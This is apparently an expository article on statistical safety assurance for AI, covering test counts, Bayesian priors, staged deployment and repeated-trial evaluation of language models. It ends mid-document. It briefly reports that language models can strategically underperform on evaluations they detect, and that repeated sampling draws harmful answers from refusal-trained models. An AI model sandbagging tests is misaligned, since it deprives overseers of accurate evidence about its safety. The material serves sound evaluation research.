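# Assuring AI Systems Without Valid Statistical Performance Data

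## What assurance asks for, and when performance data are valid

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that aims to show that a system will not cause serious harm more often than people will tolerate. Manufacturers of aircraft, nuclear plants, trains and medical devices must do this before their products enter service, and regulators check the work. Engineers developed the methods for machines they designed piece by piece from a written specification. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly learn their behaviour from data instead, and the older methods suit them poorly. One result is disagreement about how much anyone can infer from good test results about harm in future use.

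Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count a system as assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. They want "rarely" expressed as a number, such as once in a million demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. Assurance therefore requires evidence that justifies confidence in a stated limit on how often the system will cause specified harms. A very safe system can still lack assurance because nobody can show how safe it is. In their view, much recent work on AI reliability falls short because it has made failures rarer without justifying any such limit.

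Engineers set out the justification in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something like a test result or a simulation, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Large claims rest on smaller ones. For example, the claim "This autopilot is acceptably safe" might rest on claims about its sensors, its software and the conditions in which crews will use it, each with its own evidence. At least one of the claims near the top is usually numerical.

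### The aircraft target

The best-known such number comes from commercial aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Any such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all airplanes of that type. The corresponding average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This figure roughly matches the verbal definition. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights over its life, at about 90 minutes each, so the event could well happen if its rate were much above one in a billion hours.

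The figure of one in a billion per flight hour is based on rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft system design caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all system causes together. Analysing every hazard and adding up the results was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

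The FAA has kept the value because aircraft certified under this approach have proved acceptably safe, but it does not treat the figure as an accident-rate goal. A calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Manufacturers do not establish the figure by test flying, which would take on the order of a billion hours. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and also looks to disciplined design and verification, so aviation certification has never relied on measured failure rates alone.

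Many uses of AI need a much weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale, which they call speculative, that matches strong assurance to one failure in a billion, modest assurance to one in a million and weak assurance to one in a thousand. It looks feasible to establish the weakest of these claims by testing, but they warn that even then the statistics are valid only under demanding conditions.

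### When test results support a prediction

One example is a neural network that reads chest X-rays and flags signs of pneumonia. Its makers froze it after training, so the same image always gets the same answer. A failure is a patient with pneumonia whom the network does not flag, and the claim is that it misses no more than 2 in 100 patients with pneumonia. Performance prediction means estimating from tests or past operation how often failures will happen in future.

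Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard formula for software of this kind. In slightly simpler notation, write p(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and let q(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. Then

P(failure on the next demand) = Σ p(x) · q(x)

with the sum running over every possible input. Engineers call p(x) the operational profile: the range of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Because the profile is part of the sum, a failure rate belongs to a system in a particular use, and two users of identical software can have different rates.

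There are too many possible X-rays to compute the sum directly, so the tester estimates it by drawing inputs at random and dividing the number of failures by the number of tests. The estimate applies to future use only if the tests are drawn at random from an accurate operational profile, the judge of success and failure is reliable, there are enough tests for the rate claimed, and the system and its surroundings stay the same. Each of these conditions can fail for the X-ray network.

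Whether the claim holds can depend on the operational profile. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network misses 1% of cases on images from fixed machines and 10% on images from portable bedside machines. In a hospital where 90% of images come from fixed machines, it misses 1.9% of cases overall and the claim holds. Where 60% come from portable machines, it misses 6.4%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a real example of uneven performance, research from 2018 in which performance at detecting pneumonia varied between hospitals, with evidence that models could exploit hospital-specific information.

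An accurate profile takes work to obtain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on groups of AI models working together, proposes splitting inputs into classes of similar difficulty and estimating each class's share from a usage log. When the log is short, it avoids firm prior beliefs about usage. A hospital could do the same with its imaging records. The test cases must also be independent as well as randomly drawn. If 2,000 test images come from 200 patients, the results will cluster by patient, and the sample may carry far less information than 2,000 unrelated cases.

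Tests chosen for their difficulty also break the condition. Zhao distinguishes debugging tests, in which developers look for failures in order to fix them, from acceptance tests, in which an assessor treats the system as though it were already in use. The hundred hardest X-rays in the archive make a good debugging set, but the network's score on them doesn't show how often it will miss pneumonia on an ordinary ward. The benchmarks of hard tasks that developers use to compare AI models are closer to debugging sets in this respect. Counting faults is similarly misleading. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each appeared, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2.

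Engineers call the judge of success the oracle. For this network it is probably a radiologist, and radiologists make mistakes. If the radiologist mislabels 1 image in 100 and the network actually fails on 1 in 1,000, most of the recorded failures will be the radiologist's mistakes. A faint shadow that both overlook is recorded as a success, which is worse for safety. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, links this difficulty to the kind of task people give to AI. If somebody could specify the right answer for every input, an ordinary program could probably do the job.

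The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate being claimed. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a system that fails once in 100 trials has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 100,000 would nearly always pass all 299, so evaluators cannot use that result to distinguish it from one that fails once in a billion. Kaur also asks that a pass reflect a general property of the system and not familiarity with the test items. An X-ray network trained on other images of the test patients might do well for that reason alone.

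Performance data are also valid only if the future resembles the past. It may not if the hospital buys a new scanner, a wave of influenza changes who comes in, or the supplier retrains the network, which can alter its answers even on images it used to get right. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also behave differently in tests than in use, since Kaur notes that they can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect.

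### Randomness, hidden failures and emergence

People often call AI unpredictable, and the word covers several properties that need not occur together. A system may behave randomly, its failures may follow no pattern anyone can describe, or it may do things as a whole that nobody could have foreseen from its parts.

The X-ray network is deterministic, so an image it misreads today will be misread again tomorrow. In principle, every image that causes a failure could be listed, but Adelard considers such an analysis essentially impossible in practice. Testing a thermostat at 19 and 21 degrees tells an engineer a good deal about how it behaves at 20. A neural network's output can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so success on two similar images does not guarantee success on a third between them. Adelard therefore finds it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random.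 As Zhao explains for deterministic software generally, the uncertainty arises because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure or which will arrive next.

A language model usually produces text by weighted random draws, one fragment of a word at a time, so it can give different outputs for the same input. This non-determinism is often a smaller obstacle to measurement than it sounds. Suppose a tester asks the model a thousand times to summarise the same radiology report, and 30 of the summaries leave out the pneumonia. The error rate on that request is about 3%. In the formula, q(x) becomes a fraction between 0 and 1, and nothing else changes. Zhao likewise holds that reliability should mean the same thing for a language model as it has long meant for software, though conversations over many turns, partial successes and disputable judgements make it much harder to model.

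*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) follows complexity science in defining emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole that nobody could predict from knowledge of its parts and their interactions. A plausible example is a network that uses quirks of one hospital's images as a clue to pneumonia. No engineer designed it to do this, and tests at that hospital would not expose the problem because the quirks are a useful clue there. Similarly, according to Lee and colleagues, developers discover the capabilities of large general-purpose models after training, and some weaknesses, such as vulnerability to exploitation through role-play, come to light only in testing that resembles deployment.

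An emergent behaviour that appears in a properly drawn sample counts like any other failure. The problem arises when the tests omit it altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. This is good evidence that the benchmarks were a poor sample of real use, but it doesn't show whether a better sample would have caught the problem.

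Randomness alone does not prevent prediction. Casinos profit reliably from dice and roulette because they know the odds and the odds don't change. An operational profile that is unknown or keeps changing is a much more serious obstacle. Burton and Herd use Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities, and decisions under uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. They see the aim of assurance as making decisions under risk and avoiding decisions under uncertainty. They think nobody can perfectly characterise the operational profile of a task as open as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation, and its distance from the true rate is uncertain. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* raises the same objection for open-ended conversation with a chatbot,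 because future conversations need not follow the distribution someone has specified.

How much missing information weakens a performance claim depends on what is missing. If a hospital does not know its mix of fixed and portable machines, but the miss rates for the two types are still 1% and 10%, the overall rate lies between those figures, and an engineer can claim 10% as an upper limit. If a network's makers tested it only on adults, their results give no such limit for children's X-rays.

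There are broadly three views about what to do, each addressing a different part of the problem. The first is to predict, by getting better estimates of the operational profile and the failures within it. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* leans towards this view. It recommends that any high-stakes deployment include checks on whether the system is operating on data similar to its training data, and clear evidence of performance under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those in the training or test data. The second is to constrain the system by limiting where it works (its operational design domain), what inputs it receives or what its outputs can bring about, so that it meets fewer unfamiliar inputs and its failures do less harm. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this for AI, using simpler systems as guards that engineers can assure in the ordinary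 way. The third is to understand the mechanism well enough to explain why it will not fail, even on untried inputs. Classical assurance of critical software depends on this understanding, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is infeasible for AI at present. The views overlap in practice. For example, a guard on a driverless car often needs its own neural network to detect other vehicles, and someone then has to estimate how often that network fails.

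## The case for predicting failure rates from tests and operation

A tester can predict the failure rate of a neural network in the same way as that of a hand-written program, without looking inside either. This is the main attraction of prediction for AI, because few people can explain how a trained network reaches its answers. The approach works well for modest reliability claims, but strict claims need enormous numbers of tests, and statisticians have put most of their effort into finding valid ways to need fewer.

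### How many clean trials a claim needs

Kaur's figure of 299 clean trials for a failure rate of one in a hundred comes from a general formula. Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p and that the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants confidence c that the true rate is below p chooses n so that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 1 − c chance of a clean run:

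(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

n ≈ ln(1/(1 − c)) / p

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an assessor needs roughly 3/p trials without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials, and a bound of one in a million takes 3 million. If each trial lasts a second and a computer can check the answers, one machine can finish 3 million trials in about five weeks.

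An acceptable failure rate is much harder to demonstrate for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 death rate on American roads as the benchmark, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet, the best known at the time, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

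The required mileage depends on which harm the assessor counts and on the confidence level. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without the counted event would be enough to demonstrate either rate. The hundred-car fleet could drive that far in about two months. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the formula gives 64 million miles for deaths.

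A clean run is also the best case, since real fleets will have accidents. Measuring a rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

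In the commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concludes that widespread deployment "will be the true test". But a fleet of that size on public roads already exposes the public to the risk the test is supposed to measure.

The 95% in these calculations means that cars with a death rate above the benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% chance that the cars are as safe as human drivers. To calculate the probability that the cars are that safe, an assessor also has to state how probable this was before the test.

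### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 worked out how far testing can go when the requirement is as strict as aviation's one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and averaged over the rates that remain plausible after the clean run. The probability that the program survives another t hours is then

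t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give about even odds of another thousand, and a billion hours give about even odds of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that critics can argue about how best to represent an observer's ignorance, but no choice of representation will close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Rushby (2018), in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, estimates that a manufacturer can afford about 100,000 hours of flight testing, while an aircraft type operates for about a billion hours over its life. If the only evidence were that those tests had no failures, the formula would give the fleet about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing its life without a catastrophic failure.

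Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing ten copies of the system at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

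For very strict requirements, both papers reject predicting the failure rate by extrapolating its decline as engineers fix faults. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to data from an experimental program in which researchers had found six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement once engineers had removed 23 faults, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of running.

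Extrapolation works better for frequent events. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied eight such models to 528 occasions over 51 months when control of a Waymo test car passed to its human driver. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model for its own past errors, most predicted that the next such event would come after roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles. A company can use such a forecast to plan its testing. Zhao and colleagues warn against using it to argue that a car is safe, because the latest software change might have made serious failures far more likely, and the forecast would stay the same until one occurred.

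Butler and Finelli found an exception, which may matter more for AI than for the flight computers they had in mind. The value of a test depends on how many inputs it covers rather than how many hours it runs. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers cannot run it much faster than real time. If a system acts only once a day, and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 months. A network that reads X-rays is closer to the second case, since a computer can feed it stored images much faster than patients arrive. Testers would then run short of independent, correctly labelled images long before they ran short of time.

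### Adding what the assessor already believes

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that confidence in a very low failure rate requires starting with very strong beliefs about the system, and that these beliefs need a scientific foundation. Bayesian statistics can combine such beliefs with test results. The assessor states a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in.

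But hardly anybody can justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates. An engineer might have good grounds for being 80% sure that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, but none for dividing the other 20% among the worse rates. Engineers often pick a curve that looks plausible or makes the algebra easy. That choice would hardly matter if there were thousands of failures to learn from, but it can determine the result when there are none.

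Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids the invented detail. The assessor states only the part of the belief that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest final confidence consistent with that belief and the data. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor specifies an engineering goal ε (a failure rate the developers tried to achieve), a prior confidence θ that the true rate is at or below ε, and a higher rate p, which is the bound to be claimed. In their worked example, p is the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is one hundredth of p.

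Infinitely many prior distributions fit the statement "I am θ confident that the rate is at or below ε". Zhao and colleagues proved which of them gives the lowest confidence in p after the test. When the test is free of failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two points:

- A weight of θ sits exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows, so that the car is only just as good as its developers hoped.
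- The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p. The car is then not safe enough, but only by a hair, so a clean run counts against this possibility as little as it can.

Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in p after n clean miles:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n ≈ ln[ (c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ) ] / (p − ε)

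The formula is easiest to read in terms of odds. An assessor who wants 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal already has odds of 9 to 1, so the clean miles only need to improve them by a factor of 2.1. The logarithm of 2.1 is about 0.75, and dividing that by p − ε gives 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs to improve them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

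| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that they match human drivers | Time for 100 cars driving continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3 years |
| 95% | none | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the mileages for 10% and 90%, and the other rows follow from the same formula. An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost exactly the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated. A sceptic needs considerably more, so CBI does not always reduce the testing required. The last row is awkward for the method's supporters, because somebody who is already 95% sure that the cars meet the goal does not have to test them at all. Most of the assurance in the 90% row also comes from the prior belief, and three years of driving add only the last few percentage points.

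The goal has little effect on the required mileage as long as the goal is well below the bound. A company might struggle to defend 90% confidence that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. If it claimed with the same confidence that they are only ten times safer, the required mileage would rise from 69 million to 76 million.

However, no amount of testing can support a bound below ε. Suppose the company wants to claim that its cars are a thousand times safer than human drivers. The assessor believes that the rate is probably at or below one hundredth of the human rate, but has no belief about how far below. One prior that fits this belief gives zero probability to rates at or below a thousandth of the human rate. Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from zero, so under that prior, confidence in the new claim stays at zero however many miles the cars drive without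 a failure. Testing can support bounds slightly above ε, but this takes a great deal of driving. For a bound 10% above ε, the formula requires 69 billion miles even at θ = 0.9, compared with 25 billion by the classical method.

A single death changes the calculation greatly. The assessor in this example also assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. After a death, the worst prior puts the favourable weight at this floor instead of at ε. A car that good would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet, so the death is very strong evidence against the favourable belief. The company would then need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about four deaths per billion miles. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, it would need only 1.15 billion. The larger figure depends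 a good deal on the floor, and would fall to about 2.2 billion if the floor were one death in 10¹² miles.

CBI is most convincing for less demanding uses. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where one failure in a thousand miles might be acceptable. If the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets a goal of one failure in ten thousand miles, fewer than a thousand failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 by the classical formula. An operator could drive either distance, but CBI requires less driving and its assumptions are explicit.

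Whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being assessed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, shows that an assessor who takes the worst prior for "the failure rate is below p" and uses it to calculate the average failure rate will get an answer that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the same point about a more general result and add that what counts as conservative also depends on the statistical model. Researchers have extended CBI to software updates, to correlated test results and, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), to the level of detail in operating records.

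### Where the prior confidence can come from

The prediction therefore depends on θ. For conventional software, Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. The assessor lowers this fraction to allow for doubts about the records, and can raise it again after failure-free simulation.

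A development method's past successes support less confidence than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should give it a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. Ten successes in a row give 92%, which is enough for the 90% row of the table only if all ten products are known to have achieved the required failure rate. For very strict requirements, finding that out takes long service across a large fleet. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

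Experts have sometimes been badly wrong to trust a system, even an expensive and carefully checked one. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*).

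Machine learning makes the problem worse because, as Rushby points out, a learned component comes with training data but no requirements, visible design or development records to examine. An assessor can still test the component, but θ is meant to supplement the evidence from tests.

Zhao and colleagues therefore base θ on the simpler safety subsystems that driverless cars usually include, for example to bring the car to a safe stop. These subsystems can serve as the conventionally assured guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour. If such a subsystem is enough to prevent accidents when the main system goes wrong, confidence in the subsystem can serve as confidence in the car, and nobody has to verify the neural network.

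This answer is reasonable but partial. Bishop and colleagues object that dangerous situations on the road can be subtle to detect and hard to resolve, so a simple subsystem may miss them. They add that a monitor's effectiveness can't be worked out without considering the particular car it protects. A monitor that catches nearly all the mistakes of one driving system might miss many of its successor's. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for driverless cars as unsolved. Until somebody solves it, the figure of 69 million miles shows how much a well-founded 90% would help, but no developer can assume that it has one.

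The statistical argument's best source of prior confidence is a component that limits what the AI can do, which is an idea from the main competing approach.

### Building confidence in stages

A company launching a new vehicle needs to know whether the first few are likely to get through their first few months safely, but it does not yet need to know whether the fleet will be safe for thirty years. Bishop and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that nothing will go wrong before the next decision, rather than a failure rate. They call the method confidence bootstrapping because a small amount of confidence justifies a limited period of operation, which then provides evidence for more.

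The simplest version begins with the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. Rushby writes the chance of surviving n uses as

P(no faults) + P(faults) · (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. The first term does not shrink as n grows, because a system without faults will never fail through a fault, however long it runs. If the assessor is 90% sure that there are none, the chance of a lifetime without failure is at least 90%.

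Safe operation then raises the second term. The assessor does not know f, so CBI again uses the worst case. If f were large, the fault would probably have caused a failure already, and if f were tiny, it would be unlikely to cause one soon. The worst value lies between the two, where failures are rare enough for none to have occurred so far but common enough for one to occur soon.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence an assessor needs for a 95% chance that a coming period will be free of accidents. If that period is as long as the safe operation so far, 82% is enough. With no prior confidence, the same record would give only the 50% chance calculated in 1993. A period five times as long requires 92%, and one ten times as long requires 93%. A period a hundred times as long requires almost 95%, because the record adds very little. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the tenfold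 case to aviation. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its life, but it might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year. Given sufficient prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would support that first year, and each year's safe flying would then help to support the next.

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the period over which the required confidence holds. The horizon shortens quickly as a fleet grows, because a bigger fleet gets through the same number of operating hours in less time. One of their examples is a special-purpose vehicle for a restricted site, with 92% prior confidence and a pilot fleet of five. After two years without an accident, the horizon for those five vehicles is ten years. If a factory then begins to add ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year,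 the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A manager can therefore choose a production rate that keeps the risk within a stated limit, which few other methods of assurance allow.

The method is much less useful for consumer cars, because nobody can claim substantial confidence that a car meant for all roads has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suppose instead that an assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres. If the company accepts a 10% chance of an accident during testing, one car can run for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the month after. But the calculation treats a very low accident rate as zero. This approximation is good only for about the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres, which is enough for a pilot scheme but far too little for a national launch.

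All of this assumes that nothing goes wrong. As a model for responding to failures, Bloomfield and Rushby point to aviation, where airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause and the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet. They cite a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. A developer that attributes a fatal accident to bad luck and changes nothing does not get this benefit.

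### The risk to early users

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, is the best-known critic of staged deployment. His talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) covers several versions of the idea, including accumulating miles, phased deployment and arguments that a system is "probably perfect". He concludes that they "won't work the way you hope they will". He thinks it is unsafe to test a car's safety by removing the driver, even if it is done gradually. He would prefer developers to expand deployment based on the strength of the safety case rather than on accumulated miles.

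Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman objects to staged deployment when it relies only on tests and experience, but accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. This is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of "probably perfect" arguments, since the simplest version of the method starts from a probability of perfection. He probably distinguishes between confidence based on a thorough safety case and a hopeful guess that a record without failures appears to confirm. If so, the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how many developers can justify the prior probability they use.

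Koopman also objects that the first users carry more risk than later ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede this. Suppose a regulator accepts a 5% chance of a catastrophic failure in each year of a new aircraft's service. In a first year of 100,000 flying hours, this allows a rate of up to one failure in 2 million hours. In a later year of 100 million hours, it allows only one in 2 billion. The assurance for early passengers is therefore a thousand times weaker. Their actual risk need not be higher, because an unchanged aircraft has the same failure rate in both years, but they fly before anybody has good evidence of that rate.

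Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethically acceptable as long as the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. They appeal to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires those responsible to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. On their account, the developer first shows that the initial risk is tolerable and then uses safe operation to lower the estimate.

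The reply works only if somebody limits the risk to each person as well as the risk from the fleet as a whole. A fleet can have a low chance of any accident just because it is small. A single car with a death rate a hundred times the human average would have only about a 1% chance of killing someone in its first 10,000 miles, so it could meet a requirement of 95% confidence in a year without deaths. For every mile it drove, its passengers would still face a hundred times the usual danger, and so would nearby pedestrians, who unlike the passengers can't opt out.

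Delaying deployment can also do harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compared early and late introduction across 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500, and in the near term in most. In its main example, though, the cars are already 10% safer than the average human driver when they go on sale. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, a developer would need billions of miles of driving to distinguish such a car from one that is 10% more dangerous.

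## The case for measuring language models and agents by repeated trials

Road testing is slow because every mile takes time and most miles yield little information. Language models are much easier to test. An evaluator can send a model the same request a thousand times in an afternoon and, with access to the model's internals, can read the probability of every word it might have produced. Agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps, take longer to run but can be tested the same way. Supporters of measurement argue that repeated trials can show how often these systems fail, even though nobody can specify their behaviour in advance.

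### Error bars for test scores

Developers usually report a test result as a single percentage, the share of a fixed list of questions that the model answered correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the list as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score is then only an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is

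√( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score and n is the number of independent questions. A model that scores 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%. A rival that scores 82% may be no better.

Many tests ask several questions about the same passage, or the same question in several languages, so the results are not independent but cluster like those for X-rays from the same patient. Miller corrects for this by including the correlations within each group when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

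Randomness in the model's answers adds further error, which evaluators can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repeats can't cut the variance by more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how varied its word choices are, to remove the randomness, because the evaluator would then measure different behaviour from what users see.

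These corrections matter most when two models' scores are close. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for such calculations, a model tested twice can get scores that differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the error that arises because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

An error bar of this kind covers only the chance variation in which questions were drawn. The pool of questions is hypothetical, and nothing in the calculation ensures that it resembles what users will ask.

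### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent processes expense claims in 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes a claim correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To complete 95% of claims correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time would complete 95% of claims if all its errors fell in the same claims, perhaps because it had misread the receipts at the start, but none if each step failed on a different 5%. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. The success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to success on the whole task unless somebody has studied how errors at different steps are related, and it is usually safer to run the whole task many times and count the successes.

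Repeated runs can measure how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, or how often it succeeds on all of them. If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts at a task, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding on all five. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can check each attempt and discard the failures, while a company that leaves the agent unattended needs the lower one.

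Two agents can have the same average test score but differ in how consistently they solve each task. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others scores 50%, and so does an agent that has an even chance on every task. Over five attempts at each task, the first agent solves half the tasks at least once and the same half every time, while the second solves about 97% at least once and only about 3% every time. The first agent is much easier to use safely, provided that its users can identify which half it solves.

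A malicious user may need only one harmful answer from many attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all the requests that drew a harmful answer under repeated sampling.

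The same arithmetic applies when no user is malicious. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate per query by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries will fail about 10,000 times in a billion. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures.

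### Failures too rare to appear in a test

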